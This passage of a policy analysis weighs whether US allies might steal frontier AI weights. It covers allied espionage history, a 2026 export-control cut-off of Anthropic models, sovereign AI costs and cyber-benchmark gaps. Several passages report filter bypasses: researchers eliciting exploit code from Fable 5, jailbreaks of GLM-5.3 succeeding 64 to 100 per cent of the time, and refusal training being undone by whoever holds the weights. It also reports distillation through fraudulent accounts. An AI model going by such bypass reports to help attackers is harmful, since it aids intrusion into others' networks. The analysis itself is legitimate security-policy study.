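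Cooper's testimony suggests that the operation was part of a pattern. It describes "Country A", rumoured to be Israel, as the most aggressive of the allies that spied on the United States. In one operation that closely matches the Recon case, its agents allegedly stole the plans of a reconnaissance system from an American company and gave them to a defence contractor at home. Country A wanted technology for its own arms industry, but also to sell or trade to other countries. An American developer that lost a training method to an ally might therefore have to worry that the ally would pass it on.

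*Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* reports that Israel and the United States agreed in 1951 not to spy on each other, and that Israel repeatedly broke the agreement. The Franco-American agreement of 1990 also failed, so a similar promise about AI laboratories would need some way to check that the parties were keeping it.

### American collection on European and Brazilian companies

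American services have spied on allied companies too, but the best-known cases concern contracts. In 1994 French and American companies were competing to supply Brazil with a system for monitoring the Amazon. According to *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, American intelligence learned the financing terms the French had offered, Brazil broke off negotiations with them, and Raytheon won the contract. French counterintelligence investigated how the Americans had done it and caught some of them paying French officials for information about French selling practices.

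James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, told Congress about the agency's successes in economic espionage. He later said the aim was to stop foreign companies from winning contracts through bribery. That motive matters under the American rule against commercial espionage, but it made little difference to a French company that lost a contract as a result.

Many other claims about American spying are harder to confirm. A European Parliament inquiry into Echelon, the interception network run by the Five Eyes, heard that someone had tapped Airbus's lines in 1994 during negotiations over a $6 billion Saudi contract. But it concluded that no case of industrial espionage through Echelon "has been substantiated", as IT World Canada reported. Accounts also differ on who stole wind-turbine designs from Enercon, a German company. In some it was the NSA, and in others it was an American competitor whose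 employees photographed the turbine.

The evidence that the NSA targeted Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, is solid but gives few details. According to *NSA accused of spying on Brazilian oil company Petrobras* (Watts, 2013), a top-secret NSA slide from Snowden's files named the company as a target, along with Google, the French foreign ministry and the SWIFT network for bank transfers. Brazil counts as an ally through a 1947 defence treaty, though a much more distant one than France. Nobody could say when the NSA had collected anything, what it had obtained or what it was looking for. Former Petrobras directors and other experts speculated that it was interested in deep-sea drilling technology. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that the United States collected economic information but did not steal trade secrets for American companies. According to a British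 document in the same files, Britain also collected private network traffic from energy companies, financial organisations and airlines.

American and French behaviour probably differed more because of who was ahead than because of principle. The United States led in most of these technologies, so it had more to gain from knowing a rival's offer than from copying the rival's product. France and Israel were trying to catch up. The allies are behind in frontier AI, so the French and Israeli cases are a better guide than the American ones to what an ally might want.

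### What American counterintelligence reports say of allies

Official reports suggest that allied collection continued after these cases, but they give almost no detail. In a report to Congress, the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which then coordinated American counterintelligence, said that "certain allies" with broad access to US agencies and companies "conduct economic espionage". They did so mainly through people, above all by drawing out information in conversation, although some also had advanced cyber capabilities. The section on allies is two sentences long and names none of them. Joel Brenner, a former head of the office, told The Washington Times (2011) that "the French and the Israelis are among those" who had conducted such espionage.

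The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) is equally brief on allies, though it gives China, Russia and Iran a section each. It says that countries with closer ties to the United States have used cyber espionage and other methods to obtain technology and trade secrets. Allies or partners "often take advantage of the access they enjoy" to collect military and civilian technologies and to acquire "know-how in priority sectors".

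These statements are good evidence that allied spying on American technology did not end with the Cold War. They cannot show how common it is, or whether treaty allies do more of it than partners such as the Gulf states. But both reports emphasise access, which also played a part in the older cases. The Israeli officers had visiting rights, and the French service recruited existing IBM employees. An ally whose officials test a developer's models, or whose citizens work in its offices, has similar opportunities.

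### Allies shut out of the bomb

Aircraft and computers were valuable, but no ally thought its place in the world depended on a single American product. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to what some governments now expect of AI.

During the Second World War, the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the atomic bomb. The United States and Britain were its allies against Germany but kept the project secret from it. Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, independently supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which gave Moscow some confidence that the design was genuine. Soviet scientists copied it for their first atomic test in August 1949.

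In 1949 American and British intelligence identified Fuchs from decrypted Soviet cables, and he confessed the following year. The cables also implicated Hall, but the US government did not prosecute him because it was unwilling to reveal that it could read them. The public did not learn of his role until 1995.

The Soviet Union was not a typical ally, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how other allies act. Moscow and Washington were partners against a common enemy and already distrusted each other. The Soviet Union did not depend on American protection or have a long-standing intelligence partnership to lose, so it had far less to lose from discovery (L in the earlier inequality) than Japan or Britain would today.

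Fuchs had come to the Manhattan Project from Britain, so the access that Washington gave one ally let secrets reach another, the Soviet Union. He and Hall both volunteered, and Hall justified his spying by the need for a balance of power between states. A researcher who feared an American monopoly on AI might find it easier to help a friendly democracy than a dictatorship. This is conjecture, but it means that an allied service might receive an offer of secrets it hadn't sought.

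Britain had more reason than any other country to feel cheated. It had helped start the wartime project and been promised continued cooperation, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut it off. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, led the design, and Britain tested it in October 1952. Congress loosened the law in 1958, after Britain had tested hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Sputnik satellite had alarmed Washington. The two governments then signed the agreement that is still the basis of their nuclear cooperation.

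After losing access to a decisive technology, Britain spent six years catching up and another six regaining access. This supports the view that allies refrain from stealing from each other, but Britain had less need to steal than most allies would, because its scientists had come home remembering much of what they learned on the wartime project.

Other allies were less patient about being excluded. The Seattle Times traces France's interest in American technology to President Kennedy's refusal to share details of the US rocket programme with Charles de Gaulle. France still had rocket-makers on its target list some 30 years later. Israel also wanted nuclear weapons. *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* reports a widespread belief within the CIA that Israeli intelligence took about 200 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a Pennsylvania company in the 1960s, although the official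 evidence is inconclusive. In 1985 a grand jury charged an American, Richard Smyth, with smuggling 810 krytrons (electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon) to Israel.

Britain is the only one of these four countries not known or suspected to have spied to make up for what the Americans withheld, and it already had much of the knowledge. Four famous cases are too few to give a probability, but they suggest that Britain's patience is a doubtful guide to how France or Israel would react if Washington cut off their access to frontier AI.

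### How often it happens

Estimating a base rate from this record would require knowing how many operations took place, but the public knows mainly about those that failed or leaked. The 2011 counterintelligence report says that many victims of economic espionage do not notice for years, and that companies that do notice may keep quiet to protect their reputation. Governments keep quiet too. In the 1980s the State Department persuaded the Justice Department not to prosecute Israeli agents suspected of trying to export American cluster-bomb technology, despite abundant evidence of wrongdoing.

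Even a famous case can stay partly hidden for decades. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, gave Israel military secrets in the 1980s and went to prison for it. In 2008 prosecutors charged an Army veteran with passing secrets to Pollard's Israeli handler. A former prosecutor in the Pollard case told the Associated Press that the operation was much larger than investigators had understood.

But some of the claims are probably exaggerated. After the Cold War, intelligence agencies needed new work, and economic espionage provided it. Companies in a commercial dispute, like Recon, can also gain from accusing the other side of spying. These exaggerations offset the missing cases, but nobody knows by how much.

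The number of countries is a safer measure than the number of operations. Cooper discussed five allies. Two had intelligence services that stole technology aggressively, and a third had a service that helped its industry obtain technology, though less actively. The fourth had no foreign intelligence service and got much of its economic intelligence from its companies, and officials had no indication that the fifth country's service was targeting the United States. Washington had about 22 allies outside Latin America at the time, so the services of at least three, or roughly one in seven, had gone after American technology. The share could be higher, because Cooper did not examine the rest. Analysts cited by The Seattle Times in 1993 thought that at least a dozen allies, or about half, had stepped up their spying on American businesses, but such spying includes much more than stealing technology.

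These figures and all the detailed cases of allies stealing American technology are also about 30 years old. Later court cases mostly involve China. American courts decided seven cases under the Economic Espionage Act in fiscal year 2010, and six had a link to China, so an ally could have been behind at most one. Allied theft may have become rarer, or allied services may have become better at hiding it. Prosecutors may also prefer not to pursue cases against allies.

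The old cases are better evidence about some kinds of AI espionage than others. Awareness collection has many precedents, from the instructions of American trade negotiators to the French bid in Brazil, and it would be surprising if no ally tried it on a frontier developer. Designs, source code and technical documents closely resemble algorithmic insights, and at least two allies have a record of taking them from American companies. No known case resembles the theft of weights. Recon's 50,000 pages would come to about 100 megabytes at two kilobytes a page, the 2011 report's figure for typed text. The 2 terabytes of weights in Dean's example would be 20,000 times as much. No known allied operation has taken a finished product on that scale, so there is no base rate for it.

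## Whether allies can count on lawful access to American models

There is no precedent for an ally stealing a model's weights, so forecasts have to rest largely on motive. An ally that can rent the best models on good terms has little reason to steal them. Between April and October 2026, allied governments gained some access to the strongest American models, lost it, and got part of it back, mostly through decisions they had no say in.

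### The June 2026 directive

In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled a preview of Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human specialist. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company shared it with a small group of partners under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before others had comparable tools. According to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, most of the first partners were American agencies, companies and banks. Anthropic also let Britain's AI Security Institute test the model. (This is the body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, and still abbreviated to AISI.)

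The European Union had no such arrangement. Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure companies use, but EU institutions could not see the findings. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the agreement was only in principle. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model, and ENISA confirmed that it did not yet have access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

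On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same new model. Fable 5 had strong safety filters and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

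Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what the episode means for countries without a frontier developer, reports that customers who used the new models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, and that some businesses had to stop in the middle of a task.

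Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for the approved American organisations, while Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could have it. Allied customers could therefore use Fable 5 again, but allied cyber agencies were still waiting for the more powerful Mythos 5.

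### Why Washington acted

The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

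Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters, which reportedly triggered the order. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but if it was right about the other models, the order kept very little from China or Russia.

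None of these reasons concerned the conduct of allied governments. They lost access because officials wrote the order without exceptions, so an ally could do everything Washington asked and still be cut off again.

Earlier American policy was more favorable to allies, at least on paper. The Biden administration's three-tier rule of January 2025 covered chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models, and it gave 18 close allies preferential access. The Trump administration withdrew the rule four months later, before its main obligations took effect. Any government could see from the rule which tier it was in, whereas in June 2026 there were no published criteria.

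The legal basis for the order is also uncertain. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. A court might limit the department's power, but Congress could restore it by passing the bill.

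### How allies reacted

President Macron of France said publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on models that might disappear overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts published an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund reports that leading figures said the order had backfired, pushing allies away and weakening their common defence. It also found that trust between American and European cyber specialists had survived because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence. These specialists' careers depend on the alliance, so their trust is not a reliable guide to how a finance minister or a spy chief felt.

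Some intelligence services were already moving away from American suppliers. In June the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence agency, announced that it would replace Palantir with a French company, ChapsVision, to process large amounts of data. Germany's domestic service has made a similar change. Such contracts usually take many months to arrange, so the order probably did not cause either decision. The decisions show that these services worry about dependence and will buy a domestic product where one exists, but no French or German frontier model is as good as the American ones.

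The companies were also unhappy with the arrangement. At the G7 summit in France that month, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition of countries with agreed rules on access to advanced models. When NATO leaders met in Ankara a few weeks later, the argument over who could use the most capable cyber models remained informal, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

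### What allies have obtained by agreement

Britain has had the best arrangement. Since the government founded AISI in 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let it test their models before release. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out, AISI joined the US government and several private groups in trying to defeat the model's filters. The relationship survived the June order, and in July AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of a Chinese model's cyber abilities.

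In September, Anthropic released an updated model, Mythos 5.1, without first submitting it to AISI. This had never happened before, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Stan (2026) reported the reason two weeks later in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had examined them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

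The White House soon dropped its objection. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. However, developers still have no duty to share anything.

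The EU waited longer. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, on the condition that it use the model only for defence, and did not receive version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Washington's June order caused only part of the delay, because the two sides had also spent months arguing about the nature and scope of the access. ENISA obtained OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

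| Who | Model | What happened | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers abroad | Fable 5 | Lost access on 12 June and regained it on 1 July | 19 days |
| AISI | Fable 5 | Tested the filters before launch | None |
| AISI | Mythos 5.1 | Did not receive it before release; White House objection reported over on 11 October | At least a month |
| ENISA | Mythos | Anthropic unveiled it in April; testing of Mythos 5 began in September | About five months |
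| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Began testing soon after release | About a week |
| ENISA | Mythos 5.1 | Had no access in September | Unknown |

Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO, but developers may no longer control who joins such programmes. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC's sources said the US government now decides who may join, under a programme called Gold Eagle, while the White House described participation as voluntary.

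No ally appears to have a standing guarantee of access. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that one might include published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exceptions for allies and some remedy if access fails. Allies might be able to negotiate a guarantee through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains. The German Marshall Fund says a transatlantic working group could draw on Pax Silica, but that the political structure for such a group is still missing.

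The existing agreements also do not cover much of what an intelligence service would want. AISI receives models to test them, and ENISA may use Mythos only to protect systems. Neither arrangement would let a foreign intelligence service use Mythos to break into another country's networks, as the NSA reportedly does.

Even permitted use exposes a customer's information to the developer. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get past the filters. The Financial Times reported that the ENISA negotiations covered how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. A tax office could probably accept such terms, but a spy agency would be giving an American company a month's record of its questions, which might reveal whom it was investigating. Close partners such as Britain may have secretly agreed better terms, in which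 case they have less reason to steal than the public record suggests.

### Why Britain had access before the EU

Britain already had a suitable institution, AISI, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos. AISI had been testing models for years, the developers knew its staff, and Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government AI body in the world. The EU's agency, ENISA, is small and still had to set up a secure way of handling the model, and the developers were in effect negotiating a new relationship with the EU.

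The EU was also threatening to regulate the companies it was asking for help. In May, a European Parliament committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing at short notice, and the company declined. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos if necessary once its enforcement powers began in August. AISI, by contrast, relied on voluntary cooperation. A developer might well prefer to show its most sensitive model to a tester that can't punish it, though neither Anthropic nor the Commission has given this as the reason.

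Britain's membership of the Five Eyes may have helped too, but nobody involved has said so publicly. If so, it gave little protection in September, when the White House treated AISI as a foreign body that should wait its turn. The EU's legal powers may last longer than the goodwill Britain relies on. The EU's AI Act now lets regulators examine the riskiest general-purpose models themselves. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 the month after those powers took effect, although the Commission has not said whether they were the reason. An ally with the legal right to inspect a model has less need to spy to learn what the model can do.

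### Building instead of renting

An ally that distrusts American promises can try to build its own capacity. Governments call this sovereign AI, and the term covers anything from hosting someone else's model at home to training a new one. They usually justify it on grounds of strategic autonomy, meaning the freedom to act without another government's permission, and economic competitiveness. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that when a country is cut off from advanced models, its defenders face AI-assisted attacks with weaker tools and its companies become less productive than foreign rivals.

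Those reasons could also motivate theft, but the norm against commercial espionage applies to them differently. A government could argue that it had kept its G20 promise if it stole a model to protect its power grid, but not if it stole one to help its companies catch up.

Matching the frontier without stealing the technology is extremely expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the world's computing capacity for frontier AI. The 50 top-ranked general-purpose models are all American or Chinese. Since 2020 the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year. At that rate, the price rises about twelvefold in the two years a country might take to raise the money for a run. Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and a large data centre to run such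 systems costs nearly $40 billion.

Leicht estimates that an allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The EU's InvestAI programme, the largest allied effort with a known figure, aims to raise €200 billion, roughly half of Leicht's total. That would pay for four or five large computing centres with about 100,000 processors each. One American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

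British plans are far smaller. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing and £500 million to back domestic firms, and has a £1.1 billion hardware plan that includes a new supercomputer. Even if none of this money overlaps, the total is £3.6 billion, or about 1 per cent of Leicht's figure. Britain's current flagship machine, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws at least 25 times as much.

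The biggest spenders on sovereign AI include partners as well as allies. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion through its state company HUMAIN. The Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, according to an index by the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington. About 70 per cent of the projects in the index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The Emirates still rely on American chips and have had to accept limits on their cooperation with China. Much of this spending therefore leaves governments dependent on the United States in a different way.

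More modest forms of sovereignty are affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can build enough computing capacity to run existing models for sensitive government work for tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. It could adapt an open-weight model to its own language and needs for less than $10 million. Such a programme would make the next cut-off less disruptive and so reduce the motive for theft, but it would also make theft more useful, because the same machines could run a stolen model.

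How much a sovereign programme tempts a government to steal probably depends on the programme's goal. The British government does not claim in its official documents that the country will match the frontier, and a country willing to be a year behind can get most of what it needs from published research and open models. A government that had promised voters a world-class national model and was running late would be more tempted, because its developer would lack exactly the training methods that American companies guard most closely. Its intelligence service would then have a domestic company that could use what it stole, as French intelligence did in Bull.

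Allies have relied before on an American service that Washington could withhold. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance, Europe responded by building its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. That was expensive but realistic, since Galileo and the Russian and Chinese systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. A frontier AI project would cost perhaps ten times as much as all three. If Leicht is right about the price, most allies could not do the same for AI. They can accept some dependence or look for a cheaper alternative, such as theft.

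### How much the cut-off proves

Those who think dependence is dangerous can point out that a single letter, sent without notice or published criteria, cut off every allied government from two leading models in one evening, and that the power behind the letter remains. Others can answer that the restrictions lasted 18 days, and that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and will fight to keep it.

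There is little sign that allied pressure ended the restrictions, so their short duration is less reassuring than it looks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter lifting them that he was acting after Anthropic had agreed to security measures, DW reported. The company also promised the US government earlier access to its future models. Allied protests may have helped, but the public terms of the settlement were between Washington and an American company.

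American customers also lost the models under the June order, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones. Those customers had good reason to complain. If developers become able to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners. There would be much less domestic pressure to reverse it, so an ally should not assume that the next interruption would be as short.

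The October reversal is better evidence that bargaining works. No American customer was suffering, the request came from the White House, and the White House gave way after a British minister lobbied against it. But Britain is about the closest ally the United States has, so its success is weak evidence that France or South Korea could do the same. The account of the lobbying also comes from press reports that make the British government look good.

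Woodward and Rogoyski rejected the idea that June was an aberration, arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. The White House's September request supports their view, as does the administration's request in late June that OpenAI limit the release of its next model. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). American officials now seem to expect to see powerful models first and to decide when allies may have them.

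Allies still have fairly dependable access to ordinary models. Anthropic's older models were never affected, and Fable 5 was available again in less than three weeks. Stealing an ordinary model would add little for most government purposes. But an intelligence service would most want the most capable cyber models, and allies get those late, for limited purposes and with Washington's permission.

Delay alone is a poor reason to steal a model. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading service takes about a year, while the known waits for Mythos and GPT-6 Astra ranged from a week to about five months. A service that began planning a theft when Anthropic unveiled Mythos might have finished long after ENISA was legally using a newer version. A service that already had a source inside the company could move faster. But for most services, theft would make sense only if they wanted a model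 for uses the developer forbids, or feared a cut-off lasting years rather than weeks.

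## What a copied model would be worth to an ally

The value of a copied model, V in the earlier inequality, depends on how much more an ally could do with it than with the best lawful alternative, and for how long. The model's training cost is irrelevant. Instead of copying the model, the ally could rent it, download an open-weight model or use a domestic one. It could also distil a model, although people dispute whether that is lawful.

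### Renting, building and distilling

An ally can rent access to the original model, so a copy would add almost nothing for tasks that the developer permits and the ally is content to run on the developer's servers. Nor would a copy save much money. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one attempt at a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

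Rented models can even be useful for hacking. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a young man in Addis Ababa, apparently not very skilled, who used Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The two models flagged only ten policy breaches in total across more than 1,000 sessions. An intelligence service could probably do as well, but an American company would have a record of what it did.

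An ally that builds its own model has full control over it, but the model will be less capable than a frontier one. Small national projects are feasible. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. But the leading open-weight models are Chinese and American, and an intelligence service can download those for free. A national model therefore does little to reduce the value of a stolen frontier model.

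Distillation falls somewhere between renting a model and stealing one. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explains that developers now often use it to produce training data. This lets them shorten or skip some phases of development, but it cannot reproduce a whole model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories held over 16 million exchanges with the company's models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner thinks distillation helped the laboratories but was probably not the main reason they kept up.

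The fraudulent accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service. It is less clear that the laboratories stole trade secrets, because it is legally unsettled whether a model's outputs count as secrets. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* still argues for sanctions, but acknowledges the objection that American developers trained their own models on data scraped from the internet. Academics also routinely distil commercial models, and Toner says most people consider this legitimate if the result does not compete with the original.

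An allied company that distilled an American model would risk a closed account and perhaps a lawsuit, much less than its government would risk by stealing the weights. But distillation probably works worst for copying skill at cyberattacks, which is what an intelligence service wants most. Developers block many requests for help with cyberattacks, so there are fewer answers to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why one leading Chinese model is weak at cyberattacks.

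### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

When an ally will not do work on an American server, its best alternative is usually an open-weight model. The latest estimate of how far these models trail closed ones is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026). Raschka took the best open models' scores on a common index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

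Several other groups have made similar estimates. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's findings on general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's method to cyberattacks alone. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai).

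| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months (best American model: 6) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
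| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates disagree on whether the gap is wider for cyberattacks. Epoch's figures suggest that it is, while CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2. There is also no clear trend in the gap over time. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests open models had caught up somewhat. But those tests compared them with American models from before Anthropic's Mythos, which was a large jump.

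Most of these numbers may understate the true gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, found that the gap is almost twice as wide on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and an intelligence service's work is more like a private test. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve the models badly and make them look worse than they are.

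An ally also has to decide whether to trust a Chinese model. It could run one on isolated computers so that no information went back to China, but it might still worry about flaws planted in the weights. A service that ruled out Chinese models would be about six months behind by Raschka's measure instead of three, so a stolen American model would be worth more to it.

### What the Kimi K3 tests measured

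A joint test of Kimi K3 gives a better idea of what a service would be missing than the months in the table do. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, compared it with American models on two tasks.

ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a news summary. The best American models reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, for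 an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it for none.

The other task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model began with access to the network and had ten attempts. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once, while two American models had finished it six and seven times.

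These results were preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so the scores probably overstate what any of the models could do against a well-guarded target. ExploitBench covers only one piece of software. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the comparison is not with the models that customers can use.

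That comparison is the right one for a service that steals the model, though, because it could run its copy without the developer's filters, and AISI notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can often undo its training to refuse requests. The gap between 32 and 76 per cent is therefore a fair indication of what a stolen American model would have added in July 2026, at least for attacking browsers.

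In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4 per cent on the same benchmark, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). If Zhipu's figure is comparable with the government testers', an open model closed half the gap in about a month.

### How quickly the advantage runs out

A copied model does not improve after the theft, but the alternatives do. Suppose an open-weight model of equal ability will appear six months after an American developer finishes training its model. An ally that copies the developer's model two months after training ends would have an advantage for four months.

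It gets less than two-thirds of the benefit, however, because the advantage shrinks all the while. If the advantage falls steadily from its full size to nothing over g months, a thief who starts using the copy after t months gets (1 − t/g)² of the total. With g at six and t at two, that is 44 per cent. The results are sensitive to both numbers:

| Lead over open models | Copy in use after | Advantage left | Share of total benefit |
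|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | 44% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 25% |
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 11% |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 69% |

These are illustrations, and real progress comes in jumps. The published gaps also start from a model's public release. If the developer had already used the model internally for two months, a published gap of four months is six months from the end of training. But an ally that stole a copy on release day would have a model that anyone could rent, so the remaining four months would help only with work that the ally could not do on a rented model.

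An ally that wanted to keep its advantage would have to steal again every four months, and each theft would add to the risk of discovery.

A copy also falls behind newer American models. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index of general ability has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gap equals more than four months of average progress. From that day, a government that had stolen Astra would have had a less capable model than anyone who subscribed to Fable 5.2.

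### Where a copy would be worth most

An unreleased model is the most valuable to copy, because nobody outside the company can rent it and open developers have not begun to imitate it. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the published scores earlier with private models. If open models trail the best public model by three months, and a private model is three months ahead of that one, the gap is six months. A thief would have to know that such a model exists and is worth copying, and would probably need awareness collection to find out.

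A service that wants to break into foreign networks would also value a model without safeguards, but it no longer has to steal one. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, but other tests support their view that the model is dangerous. Epoch's researchers used it to turn security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Uren thinks that straightforward hacking no longer needs a frontier model.

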